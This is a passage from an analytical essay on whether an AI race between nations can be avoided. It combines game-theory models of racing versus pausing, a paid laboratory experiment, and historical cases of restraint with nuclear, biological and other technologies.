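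Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the race is instead a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. They started from the premise that makes people want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system that could overpower other great powers could also overpower the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The few people in command of it could also overthrow their own democracy. If military power grew gradually instead, rivals could keep up, and there would be less reason to race.

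In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual defection 1. A lone defector should get 2 and a lone cooperator 0, but their printed table swaps these two figures, which would make cooperating the best choice whatever the other side did. With the figures corrected, a side should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Because a high payoff from mutual cooperation lowers the confidence each side needs, Katzke and Futerman think that verification of a treaty could work even if it were far from perfect.

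They give an example in which the United States thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then go ahead with its project. The 10 per cent is their assumption, and some people would put it much lower. The example also holds the 20 per cent fixed, although a verified agreement is meant to reduce it.

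The forum post calculates the risk of disaster above which a side does better not to build, provided the other side also holds back. If neither builds, nothing changes, so building is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of disaster times the harm it would do. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The post's author pointed out that Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10 per cent or more. A commenter replied that a leader might also value winning very highly for personal reasons, since superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

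In a third possibility, called deadlock, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause, so even complete trust between them would not stop it. This can happen if they think disaster is unlikely and that they would gain more by winning than they would lose if the other side won. Barnett's view that companies build AI because they think the gamble is a good one is close to this.

But a prisoner's dilemma is a textbook case for a rule that binds both players. So even if Ash is right that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, his conclusion depends on his separate claim that nobody could enforce a treaty.

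### Four outcomes of a race between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which any of several games can arise. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause, and four quantities determine their choices.

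The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead, with 0 for parity. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing a race that ends safely is as good as winning it, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control of the AI, C, is measured on the same scale, so a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −C. C can be greater than 1, which means that losing control would do more harm than a safe win would do good. The last quantity is technological uncertainty, σ. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it works more like luck, since a high σ makes a given lead matter less.

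If both sides make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A side that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on the capability scale, but runs a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. A side that pauses and still wins runs no risk of disaster.

The 15 per cent is a judgement informed by surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe on this scale. Median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 per cent, while an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express in September 2026, wrongly called the 15 per cent a survey median. The survey questions also covered AI in general, whereas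 the figure in the model should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which could be much smaller.

Four outcomes are possible.

- In Safe Harmony, both sides pause because they fear disaster more than they want to win.
- In Preemption, both race, and this is the only equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma falls under this heading.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and each side does what it expects the other to do.
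- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the values of C that separate these outcomes. In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and both sides at parity, Preemption holds while C is below about 1.6, Trust holds from there to about 8.9, and both sides pause above that. If W falls to 0.7, the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If W stays at 1 but the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, there is no Trust region. Preemption then holds until C reaches about 1.4, and Subversion holds from there to about 3.6.

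Sinha used the model to criticize Amodei's plan for American companies to slow down while export controls keep advanced chips from China. He thought the plan assumed Subversion, and argued that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear disaster more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support his claim about the laggard's motives. When the gap widens from 0 to 0.2, the C at which the laggard would join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6, because a laggard that far behind would almost certainly lose if it paused.

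But a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win by racing. With a lead of 0.2, a laggard that races against a paused frontrunner wins 38 per cent of the time, so the total risk of disaster is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race. With a lead of 0.4, the laggard wins 8 per cent of the time and the risk is about 1 per cent. In this model, chip controls that widen the gap could make the world safer even if the laggard still chose to race.

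### A worked example

In a simpler game, invented here for illustration, two equal rivals each choose to race or pause. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 minus W, and a disaster minus C. Each racer independently adds a 15 per cent risk of disaster, so the risk is 27.75 per cent if both race. A lone racer always wins, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

When W = 1, losing is worth nothing. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If you race alone, you can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. If you pause while your rival races, you lose for certain and still bear the risk, so you can expect −0.15C. If both race, each can expect 0.36 − 0.28C, to two decimals.

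| Your expected result (W = 1) | C = 2 | C = 2.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You race, your rival pauses | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| You pause, your rival races | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| Both race | −0.19 | −0.33 | −0.47 |

At C = 2, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with −0.19, when they could each have had 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds whenever C is below about 2.33. When C is above about 2.83, pausing is best even against a rival who races, because a second racer nearly doubles the danger. Between those two values, each side does best by copying the other.

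The trust needed to pause falls quickly as C rises within that narrow band. At C = 2.4, pausing makes sense only if you are at least 85 per cent sure that your rival will pause too. The threshold is 63 per cent at C = 2.5 and 24 per cent at C = 2.7.

Reducing the prize has a larger effect. With W = 0.5, the thresholds fall from 2.33 and 2.83 to about 0.67 and 0.92, so both sides pause even if a disaster is only as far below zero as a win is above it. When Trump says that whoever wins with AI wins, he is in effect setting W at 1, the value at which restraint is hardest. Estimating the actual size of the advantage requires evidence about AI and military power.

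The result also depends on the 15 per cent risk assumed for each racer. If each adds only a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds for W = 1 rise to 9 and 9.5. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about their rivalry and still choose differently because one trusts its engineers more.

The value of C is partly a moral judgement. Someone who thinks that a world under a rival's superintelligence is no better than extinction has C = 0 and should always race. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, took the opposite view when some feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. He said that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity.

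The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published a similar model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeated play, sudden new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry less stable. Adding shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

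### When the size of the disaster drops out

All of this suggests that a race should slow down as people come to fear disaster more. Tan (2025), a finance scholar, reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan considered two players who can each deploy AGI first. The leader pays the cost of deploying it and gets its value if it is safe, while the follower gets little or nothing. If it isn't safe, both suffer the same disaster. Because a player suffers that disaster whether leading or following, it cancels out when the player compares the two. Each player therefore deploys as soon as leading is better than following, however terrible the disaster would be.

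Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. A player will deploy once AGI is worth more than 11.8. But if a disaster would cost each player 100, a player can expect to gain from deployment only when AGI is worth more than 29.4, and if it would cost 1,000, only above 188. Tan called the range between 11.8 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", where rational players deploy a technology that they expect to leave them worse off. A worse disaster makes the region larger and deters nobody. He contrasted this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back.

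The disagreement depends on whether waiting lowers the total risk. In the worked example it does, because each racer is a separate source of danger. Suppose instead that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If your rival races, the risk is 15 per cent whether or not you join in, and joining gives you half the chance of winning. With W = 1 you gain 0.425 by racing, and C makes no difference, as Tan found. But if your rival pauses, only your system can cause a disaster, and you still do better to pause if C is above 2.33. So a mutual pause remains an equilibrium even when the cancellation occurs, although it is no longer safe to pause alone.

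Tan's players never reach that equilibrium because he starts the analysis with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He says this is why his result differs from that of an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Because Tan assumes the rival's acceleration is inevitable, his mathematics can't be evidence that it is. His safety formula makes AI safer the longer its builders work on safety, so both players would gain by waiting together.

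Waiting can also help in other ways. In Roussel and colleagues' model, as in Tan's, only the winner's choice affects the risk, but a cautious state can still win. When the two states are at parity and there is little uncertainty, one that pauses while its rival races has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first with a safe system. A loser might also carry on and build a second dangerous system. Neither Roussel and colleagues' main model nor the forum post's includes this possibility. If it is likely, a country that drops out removes a hazard, but not if the first superintelligence would prevent all others.

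The assumption matters for policy. Some people expect a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to frighten governments into cooperating. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a warning shot could do this by raising C. Tan thinks it would fail unless it also led governments to change the payoffs, and that it might even speed up the race, because a player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster. With the figures above and a disaster costing 100, a player who thinks its AI is 5 percentage points safer than its rival's will deploy at 5.9 instead of 11.8. Both players can believe this at once. The result is uncomfortable for companies that join the race to make it safer.

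Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail and proposes two binding measures. The first would require developers to deposit money, which they would forfeit if they deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each player to remove the problem completely. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second measure is a treaty that shares the gains. In the example above, guaranteeing the follower 37.5 per cent of AGI's value would be enough to prevent premature deployment if a disaster would cost 100. If it would cost 1,000, the share would have to be about 48 per cent.

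He was less confident about inspections. While both sides are years from success, inspections would allow the leader to take its time, but near the end they could show the side that was behind that it was about to lose and prompt a last-minute sprint.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a similar trap for companies. In the model, when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve the outcome under some conditions.

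### People playing the race for money

Models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a race online. They recruited 471 participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant played against one stranger, and both acted as companies competing for technological supremacy.

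In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

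Unsafe choices carried a delayed risk for winners but not for losers. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The data supported none of the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum were no more careful than players facing 60 per cent. In the main analysis, the two groups chose the unsafe option 56.4 and 55.8 per cent of the time. People's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played either.

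The rules help to explain the first result. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. That choice carries a setback risk of under 7 per cent in the group with the 60 per cent maximum and 10 per cent in the group with the 90 per cent maximum. A player who makes it can expect about 103 units in the first group and 99 in the second, compared with 59 in either group for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

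After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a 10 per cent maximum, who played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Lower risk may not explain this rate, because these people played months later and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in unsafe play between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

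The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of a player choosing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had done so in the previous round. The analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally more aggressive than others, showed a weaker link that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

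The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect was barely significant, and only in one version of the analysis. When a player had just played unsafe and their rival had played safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is a strong claim to make from these results. There is better evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which fits the copying that a trust dilemma predicts.

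The experiment can't settle Tan's disagreement with Roussel and colleagues, because a setback took the winner's money but did not affect the other player. Neither player had any reason to fear the other's carelessness, so the game lacked the shared fear of disaster that makes a mutual pause possible in the models.

### From players to states

A government is made up of many players with different preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders compete for office every few years, so a policy that serves the country over decades may lose to one that helps win the next election. China's leaders have domestic rivals and priorities of their own. A president might personally assign C a very high value and still race because opponents would call a pause a surrender.

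Neither side can be sure of the other's C. A government that says it fears losing control of AI may mean it, or may just want its rival to slow down. Participants in the experiment could see their opponent's every move and the exact score and risk. American and Chinese officials have to infer these things from chip purchases, published models and intelligence reports, and if each side misreads the other, they could race even though both would have honoured a pause.

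The models also simplify a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' version, it removes the risk entirely, delays no benefits, and still ends with somebody owning a safe superintelligence. A real pause might only reduce the risk, and it would postpone any good AI can do. But real governments have more than two options. They can slow down a little, watch what the other side does and speed up again, which makes a first step towards restraint less risky than a single all-or-nothing choice.

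## Historical cases of technologies stopped, delayed or built anyway

Game theory can show that two rivals could both hold back from a useful technology, but not whether people have ever done so. Barnett and colleagues think people seldom have. They argue that humanity will build AI whatever it chooses, and most of their evidence is historical: inventions that several people made at the same time, distant civilisations that developed in similar ways, and bans that failed.

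### Mechanize's evidence

Barnett and colleagues infer that technologies form a tree, which people discover rather than design. The telescope, for example, had to wait until people could grind lenses. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, someone soon makes it, and often several people do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt aluminium, which dissolves its oxide in molten cryolite and passes a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Bell and Gray filed rival patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.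 Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues give Mexico in 1519 as an example of convergence, when Hernán Cortés met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Spain and the Aztecs both had irrigated farming, street grids around public squares, the number zero, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), which separately evolved eyes with much the same camera-like design.

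Other attempts to restrain technologies failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the government. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it.

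Barnett and colleagues discuss two possible counterexamples. Many countries restrict nuclear power, but they can burn coal or gas instead, so they give up little. They call human cloning a "genuine counterexample", but argue that a country that cloned people would wait decades or centuries for any competitive benefit, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and say attempts to prevent those will fail.

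Simultaneous invention is weak evidence that a technology will be built regardless of efforts to stop it. Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process for making cheap aluminium, but nobody was trying to stop either of them. Their case, like the telephone, shows that if one inventor had stopped, another would have succeeded. It doesn't show that the technology would have been built if the whole field had stopped.

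Cortés had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs had, and with the help of local allies he took their capital in 1521. The two civilisations had clearly not developed the same technologies on the same schedule, which is evidence against the claim that a technology will be built regardless. But the case also supports the claim that it is better to own a technology than to be subject to it, because the side without these technologies lost. Fear of that outcome drives governments to race.

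Printing, factory machinery and encryption all existed before governments tried to restrain them, so these were failures to stop a technology from spreading. Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied cases of restraint, argued in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread. Few countries are good at inventing, whereas many can copy a proven design. Catholic rulers also wanted to keep printing and choose what printers could print.

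Nuclear weapons are Mechanize's best example, because nothing else does what they do. Yet states abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas numbered at roughly 31 to 38 in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Some of the states that stopped had American protection as a substitute. This record is encouraging if a technology's danger grows with the number of owners, but much less so if a single owner can cause a disaster.

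### Wheels, concrete and solar panels

Drago answered the Aztec example by pointing to the wheel. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians say this was because they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replied that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry goods on their backs. On steep ground a cart without a strong animal may have saved little work, so perhaps the wheel wasn't worth adopting. His other examples are harder to explain that way. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again for about fifteen centuries. The Roman recipe for concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

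A determinist can reply that carts, gears and good concrete reached everyone eventually. Drago called this reply unfalsifiable. He made the same objection to the exception for technologies without a decisive advantage, because if every technology that people decline to build turns out to have been unimportant, no case could count against the theory.

The complaint is fair as long as people judge a technology's importance in hindsight, but the theory becomes testable if they use estimates from the time. Someone could list the technologies that generals, investors and scientists in 1950 expected to be decisive, then check how many had been built by 1980. Neither Mechanize nor Drago has done this.

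Drago's strongest example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to be substitutes for coal, but governments subsidised them for years because of climate change, and they became competitive. The availability of substitutes is therefore partly a result of policy. Barnett and colleagues treat it as a fixed fact about a technology when they say that societies can restrict an energy source because substitutes are available. The example is better evidence that people can steer technology than that they can give one up, because subsidies changed the order in which energy technologies matured, but the world still burns a great deal of coal.

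### The race against a German bomb

Altman's 2015 email proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as able and as well informed as his own. He was right, but they had judged that a bomb would take more effort than Germany could spare during the war. Germany decided not to give the bomb priority at about the time the United States moved from research to production.

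By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, whose team was searching captured German laboratories, found that Germany had no atomic bomb and no prospect of one soon, but the American project continued.

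Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the only scientist known to have left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because Germany was out of the race. He had joined to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled why others with similar motives had stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

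Glover thought that refusing to do harmful work can matter by influencing colleagues, but Rotblat had no chance to influence his. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file that wrongly accused Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife in Poland.

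In 1942 Groves had good reason to fear a German bomb, and wrongly believing that Germany had none could have lost the Allies the war. But the same reasoning can justify racing as long as any uncertainty remains, and a rival can seldom prove that it isn't building something. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes a second mistaken race. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The US Army and Navy disagreed, but officials sidelined them and kept the true figures secret for years. The article argues that better assessments could have delayed the missiles that now leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

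The history of the atomic bomb also suggests how quickly someone else would have built it. Ord (2022) describes it as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the Second World War attempted to build one. Only the American project, which Britain joined, succeeded before the war ended. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years and six weeks after the first American test, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for it. Someone would probably have built the bomb eventually, but its completion in 1945 depended on one government's decision to spend enormous sums, and the Soviet test in 1949 depended partly on that decision too.

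### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started a debate in Washington that closely resembles today's debate about superintelligence. Some physicists, led by Edward Teller, wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. They argued that the Soviets would build one sooner or later and that the United States would become a second-class power if it held back.

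The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, although its members thought a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. They answered the argument that the Soviets might build one by saying that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They wrote that even without inspectors it was "highly probable" that instruments would detect another country's test, and that nobody could be confident of a design without testing it.

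President Truman rejected the advice. On 31 January 1950 he announced, in Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) records that David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed the hydrogen bomb, had by then decided that stopping it was impossible and accepted a recommendation to proceed. In March Truman secretly approved an all-out programme.

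The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, considered what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. He argued that the Soviets would probably have needed until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have learned from the American test that a much better design existed, or had its fallout, which may have given them clues to that design. A smaller Soviet test in August 1953 would have alarmed Washington into starting a crash programme and building a hydrogen bomb by about 1956. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets still succeeded in 1955, at about the same time as the Americans. Meanwhile the United States would have had a 500-kiloton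 fission bomb, which York thought was powerful enough to keep the country safe.

York put the chance of avoiding the hydrogen bomb altogether at well below even. Avoiding it would have required the delay to last until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin, who would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But York had already assumed that the Soviets would press on when he estimated a two- or three-year delay. If he is right, a country with a lead could have waited at little risk to itself, and the claim that the rival would build the weapon anyway, though true, was not enough to justify building it.

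York's alternative histories are conjectures. In 1950, the United States seemed to have little to lose by holding back from the hydrogen bomb, because large fission bombs could do most of what generals wanted from it. A similar calculation about AI would depend on whether a substitute existed.

### Agreements that people could and couldn't check

An earlier attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, had failed. It would have put atomic energy under an international authority but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from this period, cites an argument by Boudreaux that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The same objection applies to a treaty that freezes AI while one country is ahead.

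The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site, and the Soviet Union and the two Western countries couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left underground tests legal. The three countries kept to the ban, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But it hardly slowed the development of weapons, because testing continued underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

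The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

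Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban is the clearest case of a state breaking a ban because nobody could check, and anyone who proposes a treaty on AI has to address it. The American case is less discouraging, because President Nixon ended the US offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States did not restart it. A country with nuclear weapons gained little from germs that might spread back to its own troops, so it could stop alone without much risk, and Soviet cheating did not decide the Cold War.

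Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared that the experiments could create new pathogens. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier and temporarily ruled out the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the early fears came to seem exaggerated.

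Asilomar delayed the restricted experiments by months or a few years but did not prevent a biotechnology industry, and the first human insulin from engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982. It gives little support to people who want AI stopped for good. But it is a good precedent for slowing AI down, because the most capable researchers in a promising field slowed down together before anyone had been hurt. They were a small community that depended on public grants, and few of them yet had companies to lose.

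### Looking for cases systematically

Examples are easy to pick to suit an argument, so some researchers have tried to collect them more widely. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay sorts cases by cause. Some delays involved no opposition. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other projects ended by deliberate choice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon for scattering radioactive material, and Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built.

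Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases but says that many need much more analysis. Some look doubtful. He attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 to a taste for more "masculine" petrol engines, but electric cars also had much less range than petrol cars. He also cites a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, but many historians think the shoguns restricted guns without banning them, and Japan was at peace for most of that time.

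AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly have fallen on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching published work. They then chose promising ones to study, and Heninger investigated three.

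- Geoengineering, in this case putting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments.
- Several countries have restricted or banned nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Safety rules raised the cost of building American plants about tenfold.
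- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards and medical norms stood in the way.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when regulators can enforce them. Scientists have particular influence early on. A single journal editor broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold, which suggests that such norms can collapse quickly. Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development, because builders get less practice. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced construction.

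The group's figures are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a table of its cases, estimates that forgoing Covid challenge trials lost up to a million lives, while the written summary gives the figure as "many thousands". AI Impacts itself raised the main doubt, which is about who would have gained. If a country cools the planet, everyone benefits, so no country has a strong selfish reason to do it. Similarly, it isn't clear that an earlier vaccine would have earned its maker much more money. These cases show that societies pass up large benefits, but they are weaker evidence about whether a company or an army will pass up an advantage of its own.

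Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that slowing a valuable technology for reasons of safety or ethics is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries could make themselves more competitive by genetically altering their citizens' children, but hardly any try, even without a treaty. China imprisoned one of its scientists after he edited the genes of babies.

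Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when nobody resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She suspects that people round small effects down to nothing, and so treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless. In her view, AI that would probably destroy its makers is no more tempting than any other useless machine, provided they understand the danger. That condition is hard to meet, because developers disagree about the danger and expect large benefits if they are right.

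### What the cases have in common

The table compares the main cases. The entries for advantage and detection are rough judgements, and the last column gives only the delay that restraint plausibly caused.

| Case | Advantage to the user | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption, 1990s | Large and quick | Weaker encryption | Very hard, since anyone can copy software | Under five years |
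| Hydrogen bomb | Large, by its supporters' account | Large fission bombs | Tests easy, research hard | None; York thought two or three years possible |
| Atomic bombs in states that gave them up | Large | An ally's protection | Moderate | Decades |
| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard | Over fifty years in the US, none in the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Moderate | Underground tests | Easy | Over sixty years for the three original parties |
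| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Few | Hard, though scientists publish | Months to a few years |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, renewables | Easy | Decades in some countries |
| Geoengineering | Large, but shared with everyone | Cutting emissions | Easy at full scale | Decades |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Ordinary reproduction | Hard | About thirty years so far |

The technologies in the table were delayed for decades only where the user's own advantage was small, slow or shared, or where a substitute did a similar job. This supports Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim. But the lack of successful attempts to stop a technology isn't enough to establish that claim, because governments have rarely tried to stop a technology before anyone had it when it offered a large, quick advantage and had no good substitute. Truman rejected the committee's advice, so the hydrogen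 bomb can't show that following it would have failed.

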